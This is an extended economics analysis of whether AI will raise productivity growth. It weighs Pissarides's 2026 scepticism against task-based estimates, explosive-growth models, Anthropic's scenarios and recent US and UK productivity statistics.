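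Acemoglu's estimate is well below even the 0.6 percentage points America would need to get from its 2007–19 growth rate back to its long-run average. The OECD's fast case would just bring growth up to the post-war rate, but neither it nor Aghion and Bunel's central estimate would match the rate during the boom. Britain would need a boost close to the OECD's fast case just to return to its growth rate before the financial crisis. These comparisons may be generous, because official growth forecasts already include some technological progress, and the OECD team warns against simply adding AI's contribution to them.

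The task-by-task estimates mostly support what Pissarides said in Newcastle about fast growth, at least for the next ten years. They give less support to his forecast that AI will fall short of computers. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that information technology added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth during the boom, and the upper half of their range for AI overlaps with that.

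### What the method leaves out

All of these totals count only the gains from doing existing work more cheaply. They leave out products and services that do not exist yet, though much of the benefit of earlier technologies came from new products and new kinds of work. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity considerably more than he estimates.

He also warns that some new products may be harmful and still count towards GDP. American students in an experiment he cites valued a month's use of Instagram or TikTok at about $53 on average, but would have paid about $19 for everyone they knew, including themselves, to be off it. He calculates that if AI-driven products of this kind brought in revenue worth 2% of GDP, measured output could rise by 2% while people became worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. He calls the numbers very speculative. Official statistics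 would still record this as growth, which would count as evidence against Pissarides even though nobody's life had improved.

These estimates also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research. Acemoglu excluded it because he did not expect AI to transform science within ten years, and Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it omits this effect. Cheaper office work raises the level of output once, whereas faster research could permanently raise its growth rate.

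By contrast, the need to reorganise around AI can make firms' productivity stagnate or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that the flat part of the curve lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies, which would push most of the gains beyond the period of all these forecasts. Neither he nor the OECD team includes this delay in their estimates, and the OECD team also leaves out the cost of producing AI and the energy it uses.

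Hulten's theorem also assumes competition, but Aghion and Bunel point out that a few large firms already control much of the data and computing power that AI depends on. If those firms can keep prices well above their costs, fewer tasks will be worth giving to AI, and the profitable share could stay closer to Acemoglu's 23% than to Aghion and Bunel's 50%.

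## Could much more capable AI overturn the argument?

The ten-year estimates treat AI as a tool that makes existing work cheaper. But machines might eventually do most kinds of work, including the research that leads to better machines. The supply of workers would then stop limiting output, and growth could speed up from one year to the next. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such an acceleration "distinctly possible", even though American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. If it happened, Pissarides would be wrong that the days of fast growth are over "whatever we do", even if he was right about the AI of July 2026.

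### Growth without a shortage of workers

Extra machines normally add less and less to output, because somebody has to operate them. A second computer may help an accountant a little, but a tenth is useless. If machines could do all the work, including running other machines, then twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Output would grow at the same rate as the stock of capital:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

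If an economy invests 20% of its output, its capital wears out at 5% a year, and each £1 of capital produces 40p of output a year, it grows by 3% a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05). If better technology doubles the 40p to 80p, growth rises to 11%, and another doubling raises it to 27%. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of such models that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

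Research matters because better machines raise output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves the machines further. But new ideas get harder to find. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a model in which, when the stock of ideas doubles, research spending must rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. When people do the research, the number of researchers limits how long that growth can last. Machines could remove this limit, although ideas would still get harder to find.

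Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied both forces in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, growth can explode if AI completely takes over the production of goods and ideas, but the tasks left to people may hold it back. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh show that growth can explode in their model without complete automation, as long as automation goes far enough in both production and research.

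To "explode" here means to reach infinite output in a finite time. If output doubles in ten years and each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years. A real economy would run short of energy, land or materials before it became infinitely rich, so a date for infinite income is best read as the time by which growth would have become extremely fast.

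### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that stay slow and can't be skipped. They work like the slow sectors in the Baumol effect, but inside a single firm or production process.

Suppose a bank needs an analysis of the accounts and a visit to the premises before it lends to a business, and each accounts for half the cost. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5 and we count the current amount of each as 1, the bank's output is

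1 / (0.5 / analyses + 0.5 / visits)

If AI makes the analysts ten times as productive, output rises from 1 to only 1.82. Even if it makes them infinitely productive, output rises only to 2, because the bank still has to visit its customers.

Jones and Tonetti derive a general version. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes,

output relative to before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

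where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They apply it to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to all the cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. The last column of the table shows a much more extreme case.

| Elasticity between tasks | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
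| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinitely good AI for all cognitive work would make America about 19% richer. That figure is too low as a long-run estimate, because it assumes the replaced workers stay idle. In the bank example, analysts who retrained to make visits could double the number of visits and raise output from 2 to 4. If workers freed from cognitive tasks doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, and did those tasks as well as the people already doing them, the economy's gain would be about 48%. More investment would raise it further.

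The last column matters even more for Pissarides's claim, because an economy far below the income ceiling set by weak links can still grow quickly for a generation. If people always have to do tasks worth 5% of costs, growth must eventually fall to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. But output would first rise 3.6-fold, and if that took thirty years, growth would average more than 4% a year.

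The evidence for a low elasticity is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of published estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks can be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour. They also note that information technology's share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if computing cannot easily replace other things. Other economists have estimated elasticities above one between occupations, in which case weak links would hardly matter.

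### How much did automation contribute in the past?

Jones and Tonetti forecast how quickly weak links will disappear by first estimating how quickly they disappeared in the past. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The two cost the same at that moment, so the gain comes only later, as the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

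No statistical agency records which tasks machines took over and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in a series of years. People could in principle do all of the tasks. By the tool's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

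TFP growth then splits into two parts:

TFP growth = improvement from people and other sources + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

For private business since 1950, the numbers are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and this gap accounts for all of the growth. If firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023.

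These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines had taken over tasks at half the rate it reported, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1, and almost all past growth would have some other cause. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. Checking whether the answers are right, however, would require an independent history of a few industries.

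### Two projections, one slow and one explosive

Jones and Tonetti then let automation and research reinforce each other and simulate the future in two ways.

In the version where AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. It makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever. This projection is consistent with Pissarides's view for the lifetimes of most people now alive.

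In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice what America has recorded since then. So the whole economy has not behaved like the computer industry so far, and an explosion starting from today's growth rate would come later.

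Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a single number, which is approximately

(0.5% + automation rate / (1 − *σ*)) / 3%

where the automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the result is above one. The historical rate of 1.7% gives 0.98, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% gives 2.1. A rate of 1.75% would be enough to cross the line, and so would the historical rate with an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The long-run forecast is therefore very fragile. The slow start is sturdier, because near the line the acceleration takes many decades.

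The numbers have also changed between drafts. The figures above come from the March 2026 draft. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19% and the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, and they attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes only about half of past growth to automation. Both drafts show slow acceleration in the historical case, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

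### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Some people in the AI industry expect far more than even the faster projection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer that standard theory allows such rates but that five conditions would all have to hold:

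1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things machines produce, instead of shifting their money to personal services, scarce land or materials, and anything else that machines cannot fully supply.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI takes over research and makes technology itself advance explosively.

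The second condition is the Baumol effect again. The fourth also relates to weak links, since Jones points out that damaging one essential link, such as the financial system, can be very costly.

The list of conditions may be too strict. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automated production can raise growth dramatically without automated research, so the fifth condition isn't always necessary. The first condition can also be relaxed for a brief burst of growth, as one of Anthropic's scenarios shows. But Moll and Imas are right that a capable AI system does not meet these conditions by itself, because several of them depend on customers, investors and the supply of physical things.

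They also recommend asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year would be ten times as large after fifteen years and a hundred times as large after thirty. This is a good check on careless forecasts, though a growth rate that sounds implausible may still be possible.

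Moll and Imas consider total GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Yet they call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. If the workforce grows by about 0.3% a year, that baseline implies growth of roughly 4% in output per worker, faster than output per hour grew during the American computer boom. So Moll and Imas reject explosive growth, but the growth they find plausible would still contradict both of Pissarides's statements about growth.

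### The case for an explosion despite bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors that help one another. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software development. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector, which creates a second, economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this condition means that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

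In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated income heads to infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over further tasks fast enough.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, total output cannot explode while machines do only a fixed 5% of the work outside software. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, at an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive machines for tasks worth 5% of costs would raise output by about 2%. For explosive growth, either tasks must be easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti think, or automation must spread quickly from software to everything else.

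*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar limit in AI research. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more automated researchers on the same chips, while greater capability lets them do harder tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If capability lags, the human researchers who do the remaining tasks limit progress, and if efficiency lags, the number of automated researchers stops growing.

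More research might also produce smaller advances. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI makes ambitious projects easier but also helps rivals overtake each invention sooner. Past a certain level of automation, firms in the model may switch to safer, incremental work. Overall knowledge can still grow faster, because inventions come more often. The paper also cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%.

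Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly object that past automation is a poor guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all tasks in the same fixed pattern, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to fix whatever is holding them back. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment instead of with the population.

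The argument about incentives is weaker than it looks, because firms had the same incentive throughout the period Jones and Tonetti measured. Care and teaching have been expensive bottlenecks for decades, and high prices alone have not led to machines that can do this work. The argument about digital workers is stronger, because they would remove the labour shortage in any task that needs only a computer, but not in other tasks.

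The blog Bayesian Investor goes further, expecting robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030 and economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that the elasticity no longer matters much once no essential task needs a person. That is correct within the model, though the blog accepts that other limits, such as energy, would remain. The forecast depends on robots' physical skills improving as quickly as AI's language and programming skills have, which is much less certain.

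### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a model of the American economy up to 2030 that Charles Jones co-wrote. Anthropic sells AI systems and so has a stake in how people see them. The paper sets an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
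|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The effect on TFP follows almost directly from the assumptions, much as in the ten-year estimates:

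TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can do × share of that work where people use it × gain per task

In the extreme scenario, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, with the gain per task in logarithms. GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms invest heavily, making the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI.

The decisive assumption is how fast people adopt AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of human tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all tasks. The modest scenario requires that share to triple by 2030, the substantial one to rise ninefold, and the extreme one to rise more than twentyfold. In the extreme case, machines would take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, twice the rate Jones and Tonetti found in the computer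 industry. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that even very capable AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

Investment matters almost as much. The scenarios assume that the supply of capital responds strongly to higher returns. According to The State of AI, halving that response reduces the GDP gain in the extreme scenario from 32.4% to 21.3%.

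The model also leaves out two things that could make growth faster. Its robots do not improve, and its research speeds up only a little because physical tasks hold it back and new ideas do not lead to further automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

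The extreme scenario also shows why Moll and Imas ask who would buy the output. GDP is 32% higher than without AI, but total pay is only 0.5% higher, so almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. They would have to spend or invest it for demand to keep up. The unemployment figures are based partly on the theory of job search for which Pissarides shared his Nobel prize. Displaced office workers take a long time to find jobs in other occupations, so some labour that could relieve the weak links goes unused.

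Growth of 5.4% in the substantial scenario would exceed the 1990s boom's peak of 4.7%, reached in 1999. One such year would not refute Pissarides, because unless AI kept improving, growth would slow again once firms had adopted it. The modest scenario is consistent with what he said.

### What the progress of 2026 tests

The evaluator METR measures the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the task length at which models succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set with checkable answers.

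Moll and Imas, too, think AI capabilities are already exploding, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such a proof shows what AI can do in research but adds almost nothing to GDP.

| Projection | Decisive assumption | Does METR's trend test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern: 2.5% growth by 2075 | Machines take over human tasks no faster at the start than in the past | Partly. It looks too slow for programming and some research |
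| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry: explosion around 2060 | Machines improve everywhere as fast as computers did | Only for work on a computer |
| Moll and Imas: 4–5% growth as a baseline | At least one of the five conditions fails | It supports fast automation of software work, but says little about spending or investment |
| Davidson and colleagues: explosion within six years | AI does all software research, and automation spreads quickly elsewhere | It makes the part about software more plausible |
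| Bayesian Investor: at least 30% growth by 2040 | Robots match people at physical work by about 2030 | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme: 15.4% growth in 2030 | People use AI for 30% of human tasks by then | It supports the capabilities, but not the rate of use |

Even for software, an AI that succeeds half the time falls short of full automation. A firm that gives it a week's work still has to check whether it succeeded, and checking can become a weak link. METR's tasks also have clear goals, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding what to work on.

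By Anthropic's formula, TFP would rise by about 3% in total if AI could do all cognitive work tomorrow but people used it for only a tenth of that work. This calculation counts cognitive work as 62% of human tasks and assumes the large gain per task of the extreme scenario. The rise would be no more than in the substantial scenario, where AI can do less than half as much but people use it for four times the share of the work it can do.

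## Do the productivity figures show an effect yet?

Pissarides's most modest claim in July 2026 was that there is little sign so far of a productivity boost from AI. American output per hour has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic, but economists disagree about how much of the increase comes from AI. In Britain, two official sources give different figures for productivity growth.

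### The figures available in July 2026

When Pissarides spoke, American productivity growth seemed to be slowing. Output per hour in businesses outside farming had risen by 3.0% in 2024 and, on the first estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, by 2.2% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 0.8%, according to Trading Economics' *US Labor Productivity Beats Forecasts in Q4*. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), where a lasting gain from AI should appear, had fallen from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025.

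During this slowdown, Americans increased their use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from 4.1% of their working hours in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If AI had been the main cause of productivity growth, that growth should have risen along with AI use. AI could still be having a small effect, hidden by other causes that move the annual figures by much more.

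The longer trend looked better. TFP grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in March. The increase in TFP growth accounts for more than half of the 0.7-point rise in the growth of output per hour between the two periods. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors at work before generative AI spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they consider AI's effect on total productivity small so far, although they think it will probably become large and lasting.

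The figures were weaker in Europe. Output per hour in the European Union rose by 0.2% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025, not far from its average for the 2010s, while in Britain it fell by 0.7% in 2024. This evidence showed little sign of an effect from AI, though the OECD wrote that an optimist could read the latest figures, especially the American ones, as "early, tentative signals" of one.

### Why Britain has two growth rates

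The disagreement over British productivity is about how many people are working. The usual measure relies on the Labour Force Survey, a household survey of jobs and hours that has had trouble collecting data. The alternative uses payroll records that employers must send to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, compares the two. From 2019 to the first quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 3.5% on the survey measure and 5.5% on the payroll measure.

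If output is the same in both sources, their totals for hours worked differ by about 2%. The survey measure implies productivity growth of about 0.5% a year, no better than in the decade after the financial crisis. The payroll measure implies about 0.8%, in line with the Office for Budget Responsibility's trend forecast. Both are well below the 2% a year that Britain achieved before the crisis, so Pissarides is right on this point whichever source is better.

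Payroll records are probably the better count of employees, because reporting is compulsory. But they don't include hours worked, so they cannot show how fast output per *hour* has grown. The Office for National Statistics warns against reading too much into the difference, since the two series follow broadly similar trends.

John Van Reenen, an economist at Pissarides's university, finds the payroll figures more realistic. He suggests they may contain "the first macro-economic flowers of the AI boom", alongside the effects of public investment and planning reform. Aubrey doubts the policy explanation. The extra public investment in 2025/26 was only about £10 billion, and the main planning law came into force in December 2025, too late to affect the figures.

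Aubrey is more sympathetic to the idea that AI is raising productivity, because the largest boost came from the information and communication sector. But part of that growth comes from how output is measured. A new official price index for telecoms has fallen by 21% since 2019, and when prices fall faster, statisticians record more output for the same revenue. Another part comes from the growth of data centres, which doesn't show that law firms or shops produce more by using AI. The survey measure also rose by about a percentage point in the first quarter of 2026, which is very sudden for a technology that spreads gradually.

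### The American figures since July

The first release after the Newcastle lecture changed little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for the second quarter, published in August, put productivity growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, and at 2.2% compared with a year earlier. *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for the third quarter, published in November, reported much faster growth in output per hour, at an annual rate of 3.6%. The bureau also revised several years of earlier figures to match new national accounts.

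| Period | Previously published, % | November 2026, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | – | 3.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | – | 2.1 |

No one should expect the 3.6% pace to last. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% during the quarter, which would amount to 3.6% if it continued for a year. Growth over the last four quarters was 2.1%, which implies that the final quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 averaged an annual rate of about 1.4%. The next revision is due on 8 December 2026, and the last one changed the second-quarter figure by 0.7 percentage points, as much as productivity growth has accelerated since 2019. Revisions can also move different measures in opposite directions. For 2025, the bureau raised its figure for all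 nonfarm businesses but cut the one for non-financial corporations from 2.9% to 2.1%.

The average since late 2019 is more reliable. American productivity has grown 2.2% a year over that period, up from 1.5% between late 2007 and late 2019, so output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. Growth is back to its average since 1947, which is more than one would expect from Pissarides's remarks, but it remains below the 2.8% of the post-war decades. It matched the 3.2% average of the computer boom only in 2024.

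### How much of the American rise is due to AI?

Optimists and sceptics are both trying to explain why the American economy grew by about 2.5% a year over three years while employment growth slowed almost to zero. These figures come from a San Francisco Fed report described in *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026).

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, co-author of the payroll study of young workers, argued in February 2026 that the gains from AI had begun to appear (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He pointed to official statistics that had just cut the count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that the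 economy was moving into a "harvest phase". He cautioned that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend.

Brynjolfsson's estimate was too high by the usual measure, which compares annual averages. Fourth-quarter GDP turned out to have grown at 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, and the official productivity figure for 2025 is now 2.3%. The Economist, which was sceptical, had estimated 1.9%, too low by the same amount. Brynjolfsson's estimate was closer to the growth between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, which was first officially estimated at 2.8%. But even a correct forecast of productivity growth would not have shown that AI caused it.

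Research at the San Francisco Fed, reported by The Economist, suggests that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of heavy investment, particularly in AI infrastructure. The official figures for total factor productivity (TFP), which also subtract the contribution of capital, are less bleak. Of the 2.2% productivity growth first recorded for 2025, more capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.4, and TFP a weak but positive 0.8.

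Changes in who is working may also explain some of the rise. If 1% of workers produce half as much as the average worker and they leave, average output per worker rises by about 0.5%, although nobody produces more. The Economist thinks that a sharp fall in temporary employment had this kind of effect, and that tighter immigration policy did too by removing workers from construction and farming. The usual productivity measure excludes farming, so only construction and similar work matter here.

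The official accounts adjust for the age, education and sex of the workforce, and by those measures its composition improved no faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. The adjustments leave out other differences, such as whether someone works in construction or banking. The OECD names further possible causes, including the spread of digital working during the pandemic, the growth of trade in services and the end of labour hoarding, the practice of keeping staff a firm does not currently need. When firms stop hoarding labour, their output per hour rises.

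A direct estimate avoids having to rule out every rival cause. The Economist multiplied the increase in working hours that involve generative AI by the gain in efficiency during those hours, for which a review of studies in real workplaces gives 15% to 30%:

(5.7% − 4.1%) × 15% to 30% = about 0.25% to 0.5%

If this is right, AI accounts for about a third to three-fifths of the gap between growth in 2025 and the 1.5% average of 2007–19. It would also already be adding more each year than the 0.1 points Acemoglu expects. The Economist considers the estimate too generous because it assumes workers put all the time they save to good use. Some may stop work earlier, and others have to correct what the AI produced. But the rise in hours took place over less than a year, which makes the annual figure somewhat too low.

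Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that American industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth after 2022, but that adoption explained little of the change in what each industry contributed to the total. The gains came mainly from parts of information services and from professional services for businesses. The Kansas City Fed ranked industries from the weakest contributor to the strongest and calculated that those producing the first 64% of value added made no net contribution. This is partly because such a ranking always starts with industries in decline, but the gains were more concentrated than before the pandemic.

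This looks rather like the economy Pissarides described, with gains in a few office-based sectors and little elsewhere, but it does not prove that AI produced the gains. Syverson (2026) compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth with the share of its firms that had adopted AI by 2025. The sectors with more AI had larger increases, but he could not clearly rule out chance. The OECD cites a larger study by Alexander Bick and colleagues, which found that industries with more AI had faster productivity growth across 31 countries in 2022–24.

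Even a strong correlation between AI use and productivity could mean that higher productivity leads to AI adoption, because well-managed firms in fast-growing industries tend to adopt new technology first. The American national accounts also have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* had to infer its effect. Its main estimate was that AI raises productivity, but the result was weaker under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

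AI has probably added a few tenths of a percentage point to recent American growth, but the national figures are too noisy to confirm an effect that small.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can also raise GDP before anyone uses it, because companies have to build data centres and fill them with computers. This spending had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, by late 2026, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of GDP than the railway boom took (reported in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*).

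Spending on data centres adds less to American GDP than the amount spent, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company imports a server for $1 million, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so GDP does not change. GDP rises only by the value of work done in America, such as putting up the building and connecting the power. Computers and components make up about three-quarters of the cost of a data centre, and most of them come from Asia.

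Estimates that ignore imports are therefore much too high. In October 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a widely quoted calculation by Harvard economist Jason Furman, who subtracted spending on data centres and information technology from GDP growth and found almost nothing left. Goldman Sachs economists later put AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* quotes calculations with and without imports by Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe.

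| Estimate | Period | Treatment of imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, 2025 | First half of 2025 | Not subtracted | Growth of 0.1% a year without the technology spending |
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | Not subtracted | 1.7 points of the 2% growth |
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | Subtracted | 0.4 points of the 2% growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
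| Furman, 2026 | Mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | Subtracted, in a model of the whole economy | GDP 0.3% higher in total |

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI-related investment gave demand an outsized boost in 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth.

Furman's newer estimate improves on his first, which subtracted a category of spending and so assumed that nothing would have replaced it. In November 2026 he used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate an economy without the data-centre boom, in which interest rates would have been lower and other investment higher. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about a percentage point of that went on imports. He estimated that the boom had raised GDP by 0.3% and reduced unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which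 encourages people to spend, brought the totals to 0.6% and about 0.3 points.

The effect on productivity is smaller still, because some of the extra output came from extra work. If a 0.1-point fall in unemployment means about 0.1% more hours worked, the building boom raised output per hour by about 0.2% over two years. That is far too little to explain the 0.7-point rise in annual American productivity growth.

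Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity gain from using AI and any direct contribution of the new data centres to productivity. He believes that higher productivity from AI is starting to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In the simulation, if companies stopped building data centres and AI shares lost their gains, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year, even if people kept using AI as before. Neither such a fall nor the present construction boom would show whether Pissarides is right.

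### What firms report

Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a study that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in 2026. Nine out of ten saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity from AI, The Economist reports, and most had seen no effect on employment either. The executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

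This is the firmest evidence for "little sign", because the sample is large and covers four countries. But it rules out only large gains. If AI made an executive 30% more productive for an hour and a half each week, the gain would be about half an hour, or 1% of the working week. Few managers could detect a change of that size in their firm's results, because sales and costs vary by more than 1% for many other reasons. And if one firm in ten raised its productivity by 5% while the others gained nothing, overall productivity would rise by 0.5%, the top of The Economist's range.

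Studies that compare firms' results can detect effects that managers miss. An analysis of 12,000 firms in 27 European Union countries by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, cited by the OECD, found that adopting AI raised a firm's labour productivity by 4% in the short run. If another quarter of the economy adopted AI over five years with the same result, overall growth would rise by 0.2 percentage points a year. Gains of this size are consistent with what most executives reported. They are also small enough that Pissarides could be right that AI will add less than computers did, unless the gains grow as firms learn to use it.

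### Could the gains be hidden for now?

Pissarides said in Cyprus that the main gains come only after firms have reorganised. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that the early dip in the J-curve arises partly because statisticians do not count the investment firms make when they reorganise.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each handle £100,000 of business a year, or £10 million in total. In the first year, five of them stop handling claims and redesign the process around AI. The firm's recorded output falls to £9.5 million, and its measured productivity falls by 5%. If those five had built a warehouse, statisticians would have counted it as output. A better way of handling claims is also valuable to the firm, but much of that value never appears in the accounts.

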